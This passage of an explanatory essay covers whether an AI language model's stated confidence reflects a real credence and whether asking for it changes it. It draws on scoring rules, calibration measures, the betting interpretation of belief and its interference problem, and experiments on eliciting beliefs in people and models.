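# Whether an AI system's stated credence keeps its meaning when eliciting it changes the credence

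## What is a credence, and how does a language model state one?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can put a probability on their own answers. Suppose a user asks one for the longest river in France. The model answers "the Loire", the user asks how sure it is, and it writes "70%". That figure could reflect some quantity inside the network that existed before the user asked about confidence. It could also be the kind of figure that people tend to write at that point in a conversation, with little connection to any such quantity. The difference matters in practice because many deployed systems hide their internal probabilities and leave users with only the written number, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. The procedure that produces the number may also change what the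 user wanted to know.

### Credences and how to score them

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is 80% confident that something is the case, and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences in a claim and its denial should add up to 1, so someone with a credence of 0.7 in "the Loire is the longest river in France" should have 0.3 in its denial. Credences should also guide action, so someone with a credence of 0.7 in a claim should find $70 an acceptable price for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true. Frank Ramsey, who worked out this approach in the 1920s, remarked that offering someone a bet may itself change their opinion.

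A stated credence is the probability or confidence that a model gives in words or digits when someone asks for it. Papers usually call it verbalized or verbal confidence. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a credence, such as a question, a bet or a forecast that someone will later score. These definitions leave open whether the model has a credence that its answer expresses.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims it puts at 70% are true. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes. Assessing it takes many of both, because a single outcome, such as whether the Loire is the longest river, can't show that 70% was the wrong figure.

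To give a forecaster a reason to report honestly each time, one needs a score for single forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one for weather forecasting. The Brier penalty is the squared distance between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squares for both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure. The single square, as in the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), is simpler.)

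Take a forecaster whose credence is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 with probability 0.7 and of 0.7² = 0.49 with probability 0.3, which comes to 0.21. If she reports 0.9, the two penalties are 0.01 and 0.81, and the expected cost is 0.25. For any credence *p* and report *r*:

expected penalty = *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is zero only when the report equals the credence, so exaggerating by 0.2 adds exactly 0.04 to the expected penalty. Not every reasonable-looking penalty is lowest in expectation for an honest report. If the penalty were the distance itself instead of its square, the forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting her credence of 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so she would do best to claim certainty.

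A proper scoring rule rewards probability reports so that the expected reward is highest when the report equals the forecaster's credence, provided the report does not affect the event. (A penalty is a negative reward.) The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward. The calculation above relied on the report not affecting the event when it held the 0.7 fixed and moved the report from 0.7 to 0.9. That is valid for rivers, but not for events that a forecast can influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 passage in which John McCarthy stated this assumption, which most later work makes without comment.

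The theory also assumes that there is a credence to report. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) apply the theory to AI forecasters in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, and they say in a footnote that they simply assume one can ascribe explicit beliefs to the model.

### How a language model comes to write "70%"

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is; at temperature 0 the procedure always takes the most probable token. The model writes "70%" in the same way as it writes "the Loire". Nothing in this mechanism copies the probability of "Loire" into the digits that come later,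 so if the stated percentage matches that probability, the match is a result of training.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the network's parameters so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that the penalty is the negative of the logarithmic scoring rule. This rule is strictly proper, and its score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Pretraining therefore rewards honest probabilities about which text comes next. If most documents repeat a mistake about a river, the best forecast gives high probability to the words that repeat it.

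Instruction tuning trains the model further on example requests with suitable replies, which turns a predictor of documents into an assistant that answers questions. At this stage developers usually introduce a chat template, a fixed format that marks which words come from the user and which from the model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more probable. The scorer may be a second model trained on human preferences or a program that checks the answer. After this stage, a token's probability depends partly on which replies were rewarded, so it is no longer purely a forecast of what a document would contain. If the reward combines accuracy with stated confidence, training directly shapes the confidence numbers the model writes.

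### Four numbers for one answer

A researcher can get a probability for "the Loire" in at least four ways, and papers often use the word "confidence" for all of them.

The answer probability is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to the answer. Researchers read it from that distribution, not from what the model writes. On a multiple-choice exam, it is the probability of a single letter. Longer answers have several tokens, and *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) multiplies their probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.65. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean instead, which here would be 0.87. Both figures depend on the answer's wording and on the prompt. "The Loire" and "It's the river Loire" make the same claim and split the probability between them.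 The same answer also gets one probability after a bare question and another after a prompt that also asks for a confidence.

The second method asks the model about the claim. The researcher shows it the question with the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True". The usual name for this is P(True). *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) computes it as

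P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

while *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) takes the probability of the "True" option as it stands. If a network gives 0.56 to "True", 0.14 to "False" and the rest to other tokens, the first convention yields 0.80 and the second 0.56. A reader who sees only "P(True)" in a table can't tell which one it was.

The stated credence is the number that the model writes. Kim and Kang prompt the model for a best guess and its probability in one reply. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, the model answers first and states its credence in response to a follow-up message. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, the model scores its own full response from 0 to 100. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model picks one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each of which stands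 for a tenth of the scale.

A model picks the digits it writes from a probability distribution, as it does any other token, and one can look at that distribution too. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid method that takes the ten digits that could follow "0." and averages their values, weighted by their probabilities. Each digit counts as the middle of its range, so 7 counts as 0.75. If a model gives probability 0.6 to the digit 7 and 0.4 to the digit 9, the number it writes at temperature 0 will start with 0.7, but the weighted average is 0.83.

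In the last method, the researcher asks the same question repeatedly with random sampling switched on and counts how many replies agree, so the model doesn't have to state a number. If seven of ten replies name the Loire, the share is 0.7. Different wordings of the same answer are counted together, and the model can reason differently each time. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers, but notes that stable answers can be wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three extra samples per question. The extra samples unanimously supported four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of the other's eight. These are tiny counts from a small preprint, but they fit what one would expect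 if a misconception in the training text recurs in every sample.

These methods can give different numbers for the same answer. Zhang and colleagues compared the written number with the answer probability in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. The correlation across individual questions averaged 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. They do not treat the answer probability as the correct value, since token probabilities are often miscalibrated too. The low correlation shows that the two numbers are not interchangeable, but it does not show which of them, if either, should be called a credence.

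### Grading the numbers

Most of the evidence on stated credences is reported using two measures. One is expected calibration error (ECE), which measures miscalibration, so lower is better. To calculate it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If a model gives 0.9 to 60 answers, of which 42 are correct, and 0.6 to 40 others, of which 24 are correct, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.12.

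AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. When the score is a confidence, the positive cases are the correct answers. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it writes 0.7 for every answer and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its numbers don't help a reader decide which answers to check. If it writes 0.99 for every correct answer and 0.98 for every wrong one, and half of its answers are wrong, its AUROC is 1 and its ECE is 0.485. Real models tend towards a milder form of the second pattern. Kim and Kang tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters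 on four question-answering datasets, and the written numbers had an average AUROC of 0.702 and an average ECE of 0.433. These numbers give some information about which answers are right but are far off as probabilities. Meyer and colleagues report much higher AUROCs for written numbers, 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for sample agreement, but these values are rough because there were so few errors to rank.

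ECE also gives a first idea of how the later stages of training affect calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six open models, using their answer probabilities on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The tuned versions were 3.7 percentage points more accurate on average, but their ECE was 0.131 higher. Using the chat template added another 0.027. Because the study compares only finished models, it doesn't show how much of the increase in ECE came from imitating example replies and how much from reinforcement learning.

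Studies disagree on how to rank the methods. Kim and Kang cite one earlier study that favours written numbers, another that favours answer probabilities for less common questions, and a third in which sample agreement beats written numbers. Their result may explain part of the disagreement. They held the answers, the written numbers and the correctness labels fixed, and changing only the text in front of the answer reversed whether the written number or the answer probability did better in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

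### What can change when someone asks

Asking the model for its credence may change the model's state before it answers "70%". The question becomes part of the text from which the network computes its next token, so the computation after the question differs from the one before it, even though the parameters stay the same. Whether the model's credence about the Loire also changes is an empirical question. The prior credence is the one the model holds before the elicitation, and the elicited credence is the one it holds once the elicitation has begun.

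Eliciting a credence may also change the event it is about, though not when the question is about something like the length of a river. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers who decide whether to withdraw their money based on the forecast. A model's forecast of its own next action can have the same problem, because the forecast is already in the conversation when the model acts.

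Training may also change the model. If developers score the stated numbers and reward the good ones, the model's parameters change, and later users get numbers from a different system. This change happens over many thousands of exchanges and persists after them, whereas a change of state within a conversation normally ends when the conversation does.

The general term for such disturbances is interference, meaning a change in a credence, or in the truth of the proposition, that the measuring procedure causes or signals. The definition includes "signals" because a question can reveal something the asker knows.

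The report can change while the credence stays the same, so a changed report does not by itself show interference. Meyer and colleagues held each model's answers fixed and asked for its confidence again with prompts that meant the same thing. The written numbers changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and under a rule that accepts answers at 0.8 or above, between 4% and 9% of the decisions flipped. This pattern could come from a steady credence that the model turns into digits with some noise, or from a credence that shifts slightly with each phrasing. The written numbers alone cannot separate the two explanations, and the most obvious second measure, the answer probability, also changes with the prompt.

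## Why can offering a bet fail to reveal the belief it is meant to measure?

Philosophers and economists faced this problem with people long before it arose with language models. A person's credence can't be observed directly, and the number she gives may be careless or insincere. The classic remedy is to offer her a bet and see what price she accepts, since money gives her a reason to act on what she believes. But the bet itself can change what she believes or what will happen.

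### Credence as a betting price

Suppose a bet on a proposition A costs C and pays S, called the stake, if A is true. The bet is fair for someone if she is willing to either buy or sell it at that price. If all her fair bets on A have the same ratio of price to stake, that ratio, C/S, is her betting rate for A. The betting interpretation takes this rate to be her credence in A. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* attributes this interpretation to Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti.

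Suppose a bet costs C and pays S if it wins. Someone with credence *p* that it will win expects to gain *p*S − C if she buys it and C − *p*S if she sells it. Both are zero only when *p* = C/S. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz gives the example of a bet that pays 200 and is fair for someone at a price of 90, so her credence is 90/200 = 0.45. The calculation assumes that she cares only about expected money, which is reasonable when the sums are small.

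The interpretation lets an observer measure a credence, and it gives a reason why credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone's betting rate is 0.7 for "the Loire is the longest river in France" and 0.4 for its denial. She will pay $70 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $40 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one bet will pay out, so she loses $10 either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

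In the more plausible version of the betting view, a person's credence corresponds to the bets she is disposed to accept, even if no one ever offers them.

Ramsey thought that betting was a fundamentally sound way to measure belief, but an inexact one. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people enjoy the excitement of a bet while others dislike it. He also remarked that offering a bet may itself change the person's opinion, and compared this to measuring electric intensity at a point by putting a charge there and seeing what force acts on it. The new charge may rearrange the charges already present, so that the force is no longer the one the experimenter wanted to measure.

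A dislike of gambling distorts the price a person will accept for a bet but doesn't change their credence. Ramsey's electrical comparison describes a different failure, in which offering the bet changes the credence and the price may then accurately reflect the new one.

### How a bet interferes

*Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014) develops Ramsey's remark into a general objection. Whether someone would accept a bet on A depends on the credence she would have in A if she could bet on it, and on how she thinks placing the bet would affect A. Her willingness to bet therefore may not reflect the credence she has now, when no bet is offered.

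In their first group of cases, the bet affects the event. A woman is confident that she will fall asleep tonight, but if she bets on it, she may lie awake trying to win. Suppose her credence is 0.95 now, but she thinks the chance would be only 0.6 if she bet. Then she should pay at most $60 for a bet that pays $100, and an observer who infers her credence from the price will get 0.6. A bet that she *won't* fall asleep also interferes, because she can stay awake on purpose, at least for a while. In another of their examples, someone bets that he will be happy next week. Worrying about the bet could make him less happy, or the prospect of winning could make him happier, so the interference can go in either direction.

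In the second group, the bet does not affect the event but carries information about it. An offer is informative if the person making it may know something. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 that the home team won a match last night, and a man who may have seen the result offers to sell her a bet on it. She thinks he is twice as likely to make this offer if the team lost. By Bayes' theorem, her credence falls to 0.7 / (0.7 + 2 × 0.3), or about 0.54. If he had offered to *buy* the bet from her, and she thought that offer twice as likely after a win, her credence would have risen to about 0.82. So with a stake of $100, she would buy at prices up to $54 and sell only at $82 or more. She would not both buy and sell at the same price, so there is no fair bet and no betting rate, although she had a credence of 0.7 before he spoke to her. The numbers are only an illustration, but Rabinowicz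 and Eriksson draw the same conclusion about informative offers in general.

The bettor's own actions can also provide information. Suppose a man is fairly sure that he is not a gambler, and he accepts a bet that he is not. His acceptance is evidence that he is a gambler. Decision theorists disagree about whether he should lower the price he is willing to pay for the bet as a result. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act using the probabilities conditional on performing it, so he should lower his price. Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it brings about, so he should not, because accepting one bet doesn't make him a gambler.

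Rabinowicz and Eriksson state their condition in a form that a causal decision theorist can accept. A bet on A is acceptable to a person if and only if

C/S ≤ P(she bets on A □→ A | she has an opportunity to bet on A)

P is her current credence function. The box-arrow stands for "if … were true, … would be true", and the vertical bar means "given that". In words, she should pay up to her credence that A would be true if she made the bet, given that she has the opportunity to make it.

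The formula reduces to the plain credence in two steps. If she thinks betting would have no causal effect on A, the part before the bar becomes A, and the limit is P(A | opportunity to bet on A). If the opportunity also gives her no evidence about A, the condition can be removed, and the limit is P(A). The first step fails in the insomniac's case, and the second fails in the football case. The highest acceptable price reveals the credence she already had only when both steps work.

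Rabinowicz and Eriksson call even this an oversimplification. While deciding on a bet, someone may notice which way she is leaning, and this can give her evidence about A before she acts. Even a causal decision theorist has to take this evidence into account. A price she set in advance, based on her credence at the time, may then be wrong.

### Betting on one's own actions

Bets on a person's own actions cause a more radical problem. Spohn (1977) argues in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* that a person's willingness to bet on her own act depends only on how much she stands to gain, not on the odds.

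This example uses numbers from Rabinowicz's reconstruction of the argument. A woman values going to the cinema $4 more than staying at home. Someone offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she stays at home. She buys it and stays at home, because the $5 gain more than makes up for missing the film. If the bet had cost $4 and paid $6, she would have turned it down and gone out, because she would have gained only $2 by staying. The ratio of price to payout is 2/3 in both cases. She would even pay $95 for a bet that pays $100, because the gain is again $5.

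She would also be happy to *sell* any of these bets, because she could take the $95, go to the cinema as she wanted to anyway, and never have to pay out. By the definition above, the bets at $10 and $95 are both fair for her, with ratios of 0.67 and 0.95. Because more than one ratio is fair, she has no betting rate, just as there was none in the football case, where no bet was fair. On the betting interpretation, she therefore has no credence about whether she will stay at home.

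Spohn accepts this conclusion and has a separate reason for it. When people choose, they compare how much they like their options and what they expect to follow from each. The probability that they will pick a given option plays no part in that comparison, so he sees no sense in attributing such a probability to them. He considers the objection that people do state such probabilities, as when someone says she is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. Spohn takes her to mean that she is unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best, such as an unusually warm day or an offer of 1,000 marks to wear them.

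Rabinowicz finds a gap in the argument. It assumes that the woman is certain to stay at home if she bets on it, but betting on an act is not the same as deciding to do it. If she has doubts, a gain of $5 may not be enough to justify risking $10. He repairs the argument by assuming only that she thinks she would probably take the bet and then probably stay at home. In that case, the offer alone makes her more confident that she will stay at home. Her credence therefore depends on whether anyone has offered her a bet, so no betting rate can measure it.

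But this version proves too much, as he points out, because the same reasoning applies to every action a person might take in the future. Suppose someone bets today that she will wear shorts next January, for a net gain of 1,000 marks. This is the kind of situation in which Spohn says wearing them would be best. So if the argument shows that people have no credences about the choice in front of them, it also shows that they have none about what they will do next winter. Few people would accept that. Isaac Levi, another prominent defender of the view that deliberation rules out self-prediction, says that a person can predict her own later choices just as she predicts other people's.

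One way around this problem is to imagine a bet that the bettor forgets as soon as she has made it. The bet stays in force, but she learns of it only after she has acted, so it gives her no new motive. Her price for such a bet could measure her credence about what she will do next January. But a forgotten bet seems to measure her credence about the choice she is making now in the same way, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep Spohn's conclusion. A defender can reply that when she chooses the bet and the act at the same moment, she has no time to forget. Rabinowicz points out that she then seems to face a single choice among four combinations of bet and act, which changes the problem.

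The more natural lesson is that the argument counts against the betting interpretation. A person who says she'll probably be at work on Monday has an opinion about it, even if a bet could change her plans. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) also rejects the betting argument, among others, and suggests several ways a theory could use credences about one's own options. The philosophical dispute continues, but both sides can agree that bets on one's own actions don't straightforwardly measure such credences.

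### Can one rescue the bet?

Perhaps only the credence someone has after the offer matters. In *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Bradley and Leitgeb describe a case in which someone tosses a fair coin and offers you a bet on heads only if it landed tails. You should refuse at any odds. They say your betting odds still match your credence, because you learn from the offer that the coin landed tails. Your credence in heads is now close to zero, and so is the price you would pay for the bet.

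To separate your credence after the offer from your betting odds, they change the story. Someone now offers you a bet on heads however the coin landed, but if it landed heads, all the money, both yours and the bookmaker's, is forged, and neither of you can tell. The offer comes either way, so you learn nothing from it and your credence in heads stays at 0.5. Yet you shouldn't risk $10 to win $10. If the coin landed tails you lose real money, and if it landed heads you win worthless paper, so the bet is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $0 = −$5. Your credence after the offer and your betting odds differ because the real value of the money depends on how the coin landed.

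Rabinowicz and Eriksson accept the forgery case and add a more everyday one with the same effect. A bookmaker proposes a bet at some price, but you must agree to it before he tells you whether you are buying or selling. You suspect that he knows more than you do and will pick the side that favors him. Since you don't know which side that is, your credence doesn't change, but you won't bet at the odds that match it.

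They disagree with Bradley and Leitgeb about the simpler cases. An informative offer leaves the price in line with the elicited credence, but the elicitation was supposed to find the prior credence. They also point out that the betting interpretation is meant to apply to all credences, including those people have before anyone offers them a bet. This answer seems right, though how much it matters depends on what the number is for. The woman's 0.54 is the right number for predicting whether she will buy the football bet, but anyone who wants to know what she thought of the match before she met the man with the bet needs the 0.7, which no price she names to him will reveal.

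A more modest defence is that bets measure credences without defining them, a view Rabinowicz and Eriksson think Ramsey may have held. Bets could then be reliable within limits, just as a thermometer is reliable within a certain range of temperatures. They reply that interference has no comparable range. Some interference is confined to particular subjects, such as one's own future actions, but an offer can in principle carry information about any proposition. This means one can't list the topics for which bets are safe, but a careful experimenter might still find safe conditions, for instance by offering bets on a river's length to people who know that a machine picked the questions at random.

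Rabinowicz and Eriksson are less sure about an appeal to the philosophy of dispositions. Some dispositions, which philosophers call finkish, vanish when tested. A wire can be disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, even though a circuit-breaker would stop it from conducting at the first touch. Perhaps a person is likewise disposed to bet at a rate of 0.7, but any offer would give her new information and remove the disposition. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this attractive, but they worry that circuit-breakers are exceptions, whereas informative offers are common. If testing a disposition regularly destroys it, one may doubt that it was there. Even if it was, tying credences to behaviour no longer makes them observable.

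The remaining defence is to imagine idealised bets, offered by a bookmaker with no hidden motives or by a random mechanism, so that the offer carries no information. Sebastian Enqvist suggested a stranger idealisation to the two authors, in which a person's credences are given by the bets that her duplicate in another possible world would make about events in ours. The duplicate's bets can't keep our insomniac awake, so the causal interference disappears. But the duplicate could still learn something from being offered the bet, so the evidential interference remains.

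Rabinowicz and Eriksson's main objection applies to every idealisation of this sort. We design the imaginary bet to give the right answer, but to know which answer is right we already need some grasp of what the person believes, so the bet no longer explains what a credence is. The objection is convincing against a definition of credence but has less force against measurement, where people routinely correct for known disturbances, provided they have some independent idea of how large the disturbance is.

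Rabinowicz and Eriksson would rather explain beliefs by their two functions of tracking the truth and guiding behaviour, and they admit that this idea needs much more work. Betting is then one of many ways in which a belief shows itself. The price someone accepts may reflect her degree of belief in a more complicated proposition, such as that A would be true if she bet on it. (Treating credence as a primitive notion, one that needs no definition in terms of behaviour, is a further option.)

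### What happens when experimenters ask people for their beliefs

Economists have studied how large the disturbance is in practice, using games in which each player's best move depends on what the others will do. If asking players for their beliefs changes how they play, the experimenter is no longer observing the behaviour that the beliefs were supposed to explain.

In a public goods game, players decide how much of their own money to put into a common fund that benefits the whole group. In an experiment Croson published in 2000, players she asked to predict the others' contributions gave less than players she did not ask. Wilcox and Feltovich, in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, ran a similar experiment and did not find this effect. The two designs differed slightly, but Wilcox and Feltovich thought that none of the differences fully explained the different results.

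Before recruiting anyone for the experiment in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) used simulations to work out how many players and rounds they would need for a good chance of detecting such an effect. They then had 264 students play a game 36 times, each with the same anonymous partner throughout. In every round one player, the row player, chose up or down while the other chose left or right. Up and left gave the row player $3.80, and down and right gave her 20 cents. The other two combinations gave 20 cents to her partner. Up was therefore very tempting for the row player, and a partner who expected her to choose it would do well to choose right.

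Eighty of the students only played the game. Another 92 also guessed before each move what their partner would do, with no reward for a correct guess. The remaining 92 stated a probability and earned up to 10 cents under a quadratic scoring rule, which turns the Brier penalty into a payment. A row player who put "left" at 0.7 earned 9.1 cents if her partner chose left and 5.1 cents if not.

Eliciting beliefs changed how the game went, but only through the row players, who had the lopsided payoffs. Models in which players learn by updating beliefs about their partner also fitted the choices better when the experimenters elicited beliefs. The scoring rule rewards an honest report (if the player is neutral about risk, as Rutström and Wilcox note), but it does not prevent the question from changing her next move.

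The wider literature is divided. Rutström and Wilcox list four sets of authors, including Croson, who found that eliciting beliefs affected play, and three, including Wilcox and Feltovich, who found no significant effect. Some of the null results may come from experiments that were too small to detect an effect. Another explanation, which Rutström and Wilcox offer as a conjecture, is that a large payoff attracts players more or less automatically, while a question about the partner makes them stop and think. The question would then change play only when thinking favours a different move from the one with the attractive payoff. This would explain why only the row players reacted, but the conjecture came from those same results, so it needs testing on new games. *Thinking Like a Game Theorist* concludes that such effects may be hard to predict, which still seems fair for now.

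These experiments don't show that the players' credences changed. A row player may have expected the same thing of her partner all along and started to act on it only after someone asked what she expected. She may also have had no definite expectation until then. Rutström and Wilcox take both possibilities seriously. They suggest that much of the thinking behind a move is unconscious, so a player who states a belief is partly guessing why she is inclined to make that move. In their data, beliefs they estimated from the partner's past moves could predict a player's choices better than her stated beliefs.

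People's choices can also influence the beliefs they state. Bauer and Wolff (2018) compared different ways of asking people what others would do in a game. When people thought about the particular person they were facing, they tended to report beliefs that made their own action look sensible. Another way of asking led them to assume that others were like themselves. Bauer and Wolff suspect that no way of asking is "innocent". But after they corrected the reports using their estimates of these biases, the way of asking no longer made a difference. This is consistent with the question distorting the report without changing the belief, although the correction depends on their model of the biases being right.

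## Does a language model have a credence before it is asked for one?

A player in Rutström and Wilcox's experiment may have had no definite expectation about her partner until someone asked her for one. If so, the question created her credence instead of changing it. The same could be true of a language model. This issue comes first because elicitation can change a credence only if the credence already exists.

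When a user asks "How sure are you?", a language model might report a credence it already has, having assessed its answer while producing it and stored the result. Or it might have no credence until the question arrives, and form one in answering. The second account looks most natural for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. After the user asks about confidence, such a model may go through its grounds for doubt and then pick a number that fits what it has just written.

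The answer also depends on whether "before" means between conversations or during one. Between conversations, a model is a fixed set of parameters and computes nothing, so any credence it has about the Loire can only be a disposition. When it reads a question, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so a question about confidence that comes after the answer can't change the activations already computed for the answer. Experimenters can therefore examine the state a model was in before anyone asked for its confidence, which Rutström and Wilcox could not do with their students, but it is difficult to tell whether that state is a credence.

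### What attributing a credence commits one to

Researchers routinely write that a model is, say, 75% confident in a claim. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers generally mean such statements literally, that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that even if models do have them, the usual tests may fail to track them.

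Keeling and Street argue for the literal reading. Researchers support these statements with measurements, which suggests they think there is something to measure. The statements can't be shorthand for next-token probabilities, Keeling and Street argue, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, not only in claims about which word comes next. Nor do the statements merely describe well-calibrated numbers. Many of the researchers say they want honest models and point out that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, which is a worry only if the model's own confidence is something beyond the numbers it produces. This argument is about what researchers generally mean. An engineer who only wants to know which answers to check may mean something else, and in that case there is no credence for the question to change.

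On the literal reading, a credence is a real state that, together with an agent's desires, explains the agent's actions. Keeling and Street don't rely on models' own reports as evidence of such states, because a system that has learned to mimic human language might report confidence without having any. They think a more promising argument is that credences best explain what models can do. For example, a model that navigates a simulated space through text commands and then describes the layout may have degrees of confidence about where things are, but it could instead be using statistical patterns in language.

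Somewhat better evidence comes from probes, which are small separate models that researchers train to detect some property from a network's activations. Probes can distinguish true sentences from false ones better than chance, so the activations carry information about truth. Keeling and Street reply that a model's desires could also carry this information if the strength of those desires happened to correlate with what is true. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees, as a credence must.

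Their third claim concerns the methods. A model samples the digits it writes, so a single number is partly a matter of chance. One can draw a hundred numbers and look at the spread, but the spread depends on the temperature and other settings, which the user chooses. Keeling and Street think that sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1 would avoid this distortion, because it uses the probabilities the model learned in training. Their more serious objection is that nobody had described a mechanism that would make a model's credence show up in its answers at all. Experiments in 2026 looked for such a mechanism inside the network.

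### Defining credence by next-token probabilities

Researchers could avoid that search by defining credence as something they can already measure. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2025) introduces the Minimal Assent Connection for this purpose, which assigns strength of belief based simply on a model's next-token probabilities.

Hofweber and colleagues don't think that every language model has beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas someone can imagine being a head chef without making a mistake. After pretraining alone, a model's internal states are good or bad only insofar as they help to predict text. A false picture of the world would be fine if it made the text easier to predict, so Hofweber and colleagues argue that these states are not beliefs. Later training can change that if human raters reward truthful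 replies, because it then selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of the standard of correctness for those states.

Any rule for turning token probabilities into credences has to cover some awkward details. Keeling and Street work through them for several simple rules, though not for the Minimal Assent Connection. Suppose a user asks a model whether the Loire is the longest river in France. The model assigns a probability of 0.70 to "Yes" and its synonyms, 0.10 to "No" and its synonyms, 0.12 to "probably" and the rest to irrelevant tokens.

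Counting only the token "Yes" would arbitrarily leave out "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up all the affirmative tokens gives a credence of 0.70, but the credences in the claim and its denial then add up to only 0.80. Dividing by that total, as one of the two conventions for P(True) does, gives 0.875 but ignores the 0.12 on "probably", which is surely relevant to how confident the model is. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" and a 12% chance of "probably" into one credence. Even if there were, the model might give different probabilities when the same question is worded as "Is it true that the Loire is the longest river in France?"

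A defender could always use one standard question. That would give a definite number for every claim, but it would do so even where the number depends heavily on the wording and the model has no settled view. Timing is also a problem, because a next-token probability exists only relative to some preceding text. If that text is a question about the claim, then the model's credence "before" the question is the number it would give if asked. This resembles defining a person's credence by the bets she is disposed to accept, and it raises the same worry that the test may change what it is supposed to measure.

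An earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024), used scenarios with several possible outcomes. It compared a model's answer to a direct prompt, its "Stated Answer", with the next-token probabilities the model gave to the outcomes when continuing a text, its "Revealed Belief". The two differed significantly. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found a weak correlation between written confidence and answer probability across 30 models.

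The completion may be only a forecast of how a document would continue, even though the name "Revealed Belief" suggests that it shows what the model really thinks. Hofweber and colleagues' argument gives a reason not to call such a forecast a belief. The comparison doesn't favour either view of when the number forms, since both allow a model to compute several quantities that disagree.

### Four standards for an internal state

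*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) recommends looking for beliefs inside the model. Bets and scoring rules are little help, because a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can see all of a model's activations, alter them and restart it from exactly the same state. The paper sets out four standards for calling an internal state a belief, each of which the state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

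- Accuracy: on questions where the model should know the answer, the values that one decodes from the state should be mostly right. If they are credences, they should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule.
- Coherence: the values should roughly obey the laws of probability, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when one rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: one way of decoding the state should work across subjects, for instance for both cities and numbers.
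- Use: the model should rely on the state in producing its output. One can test this by altering the state and seeing whether the output changes accordingly.

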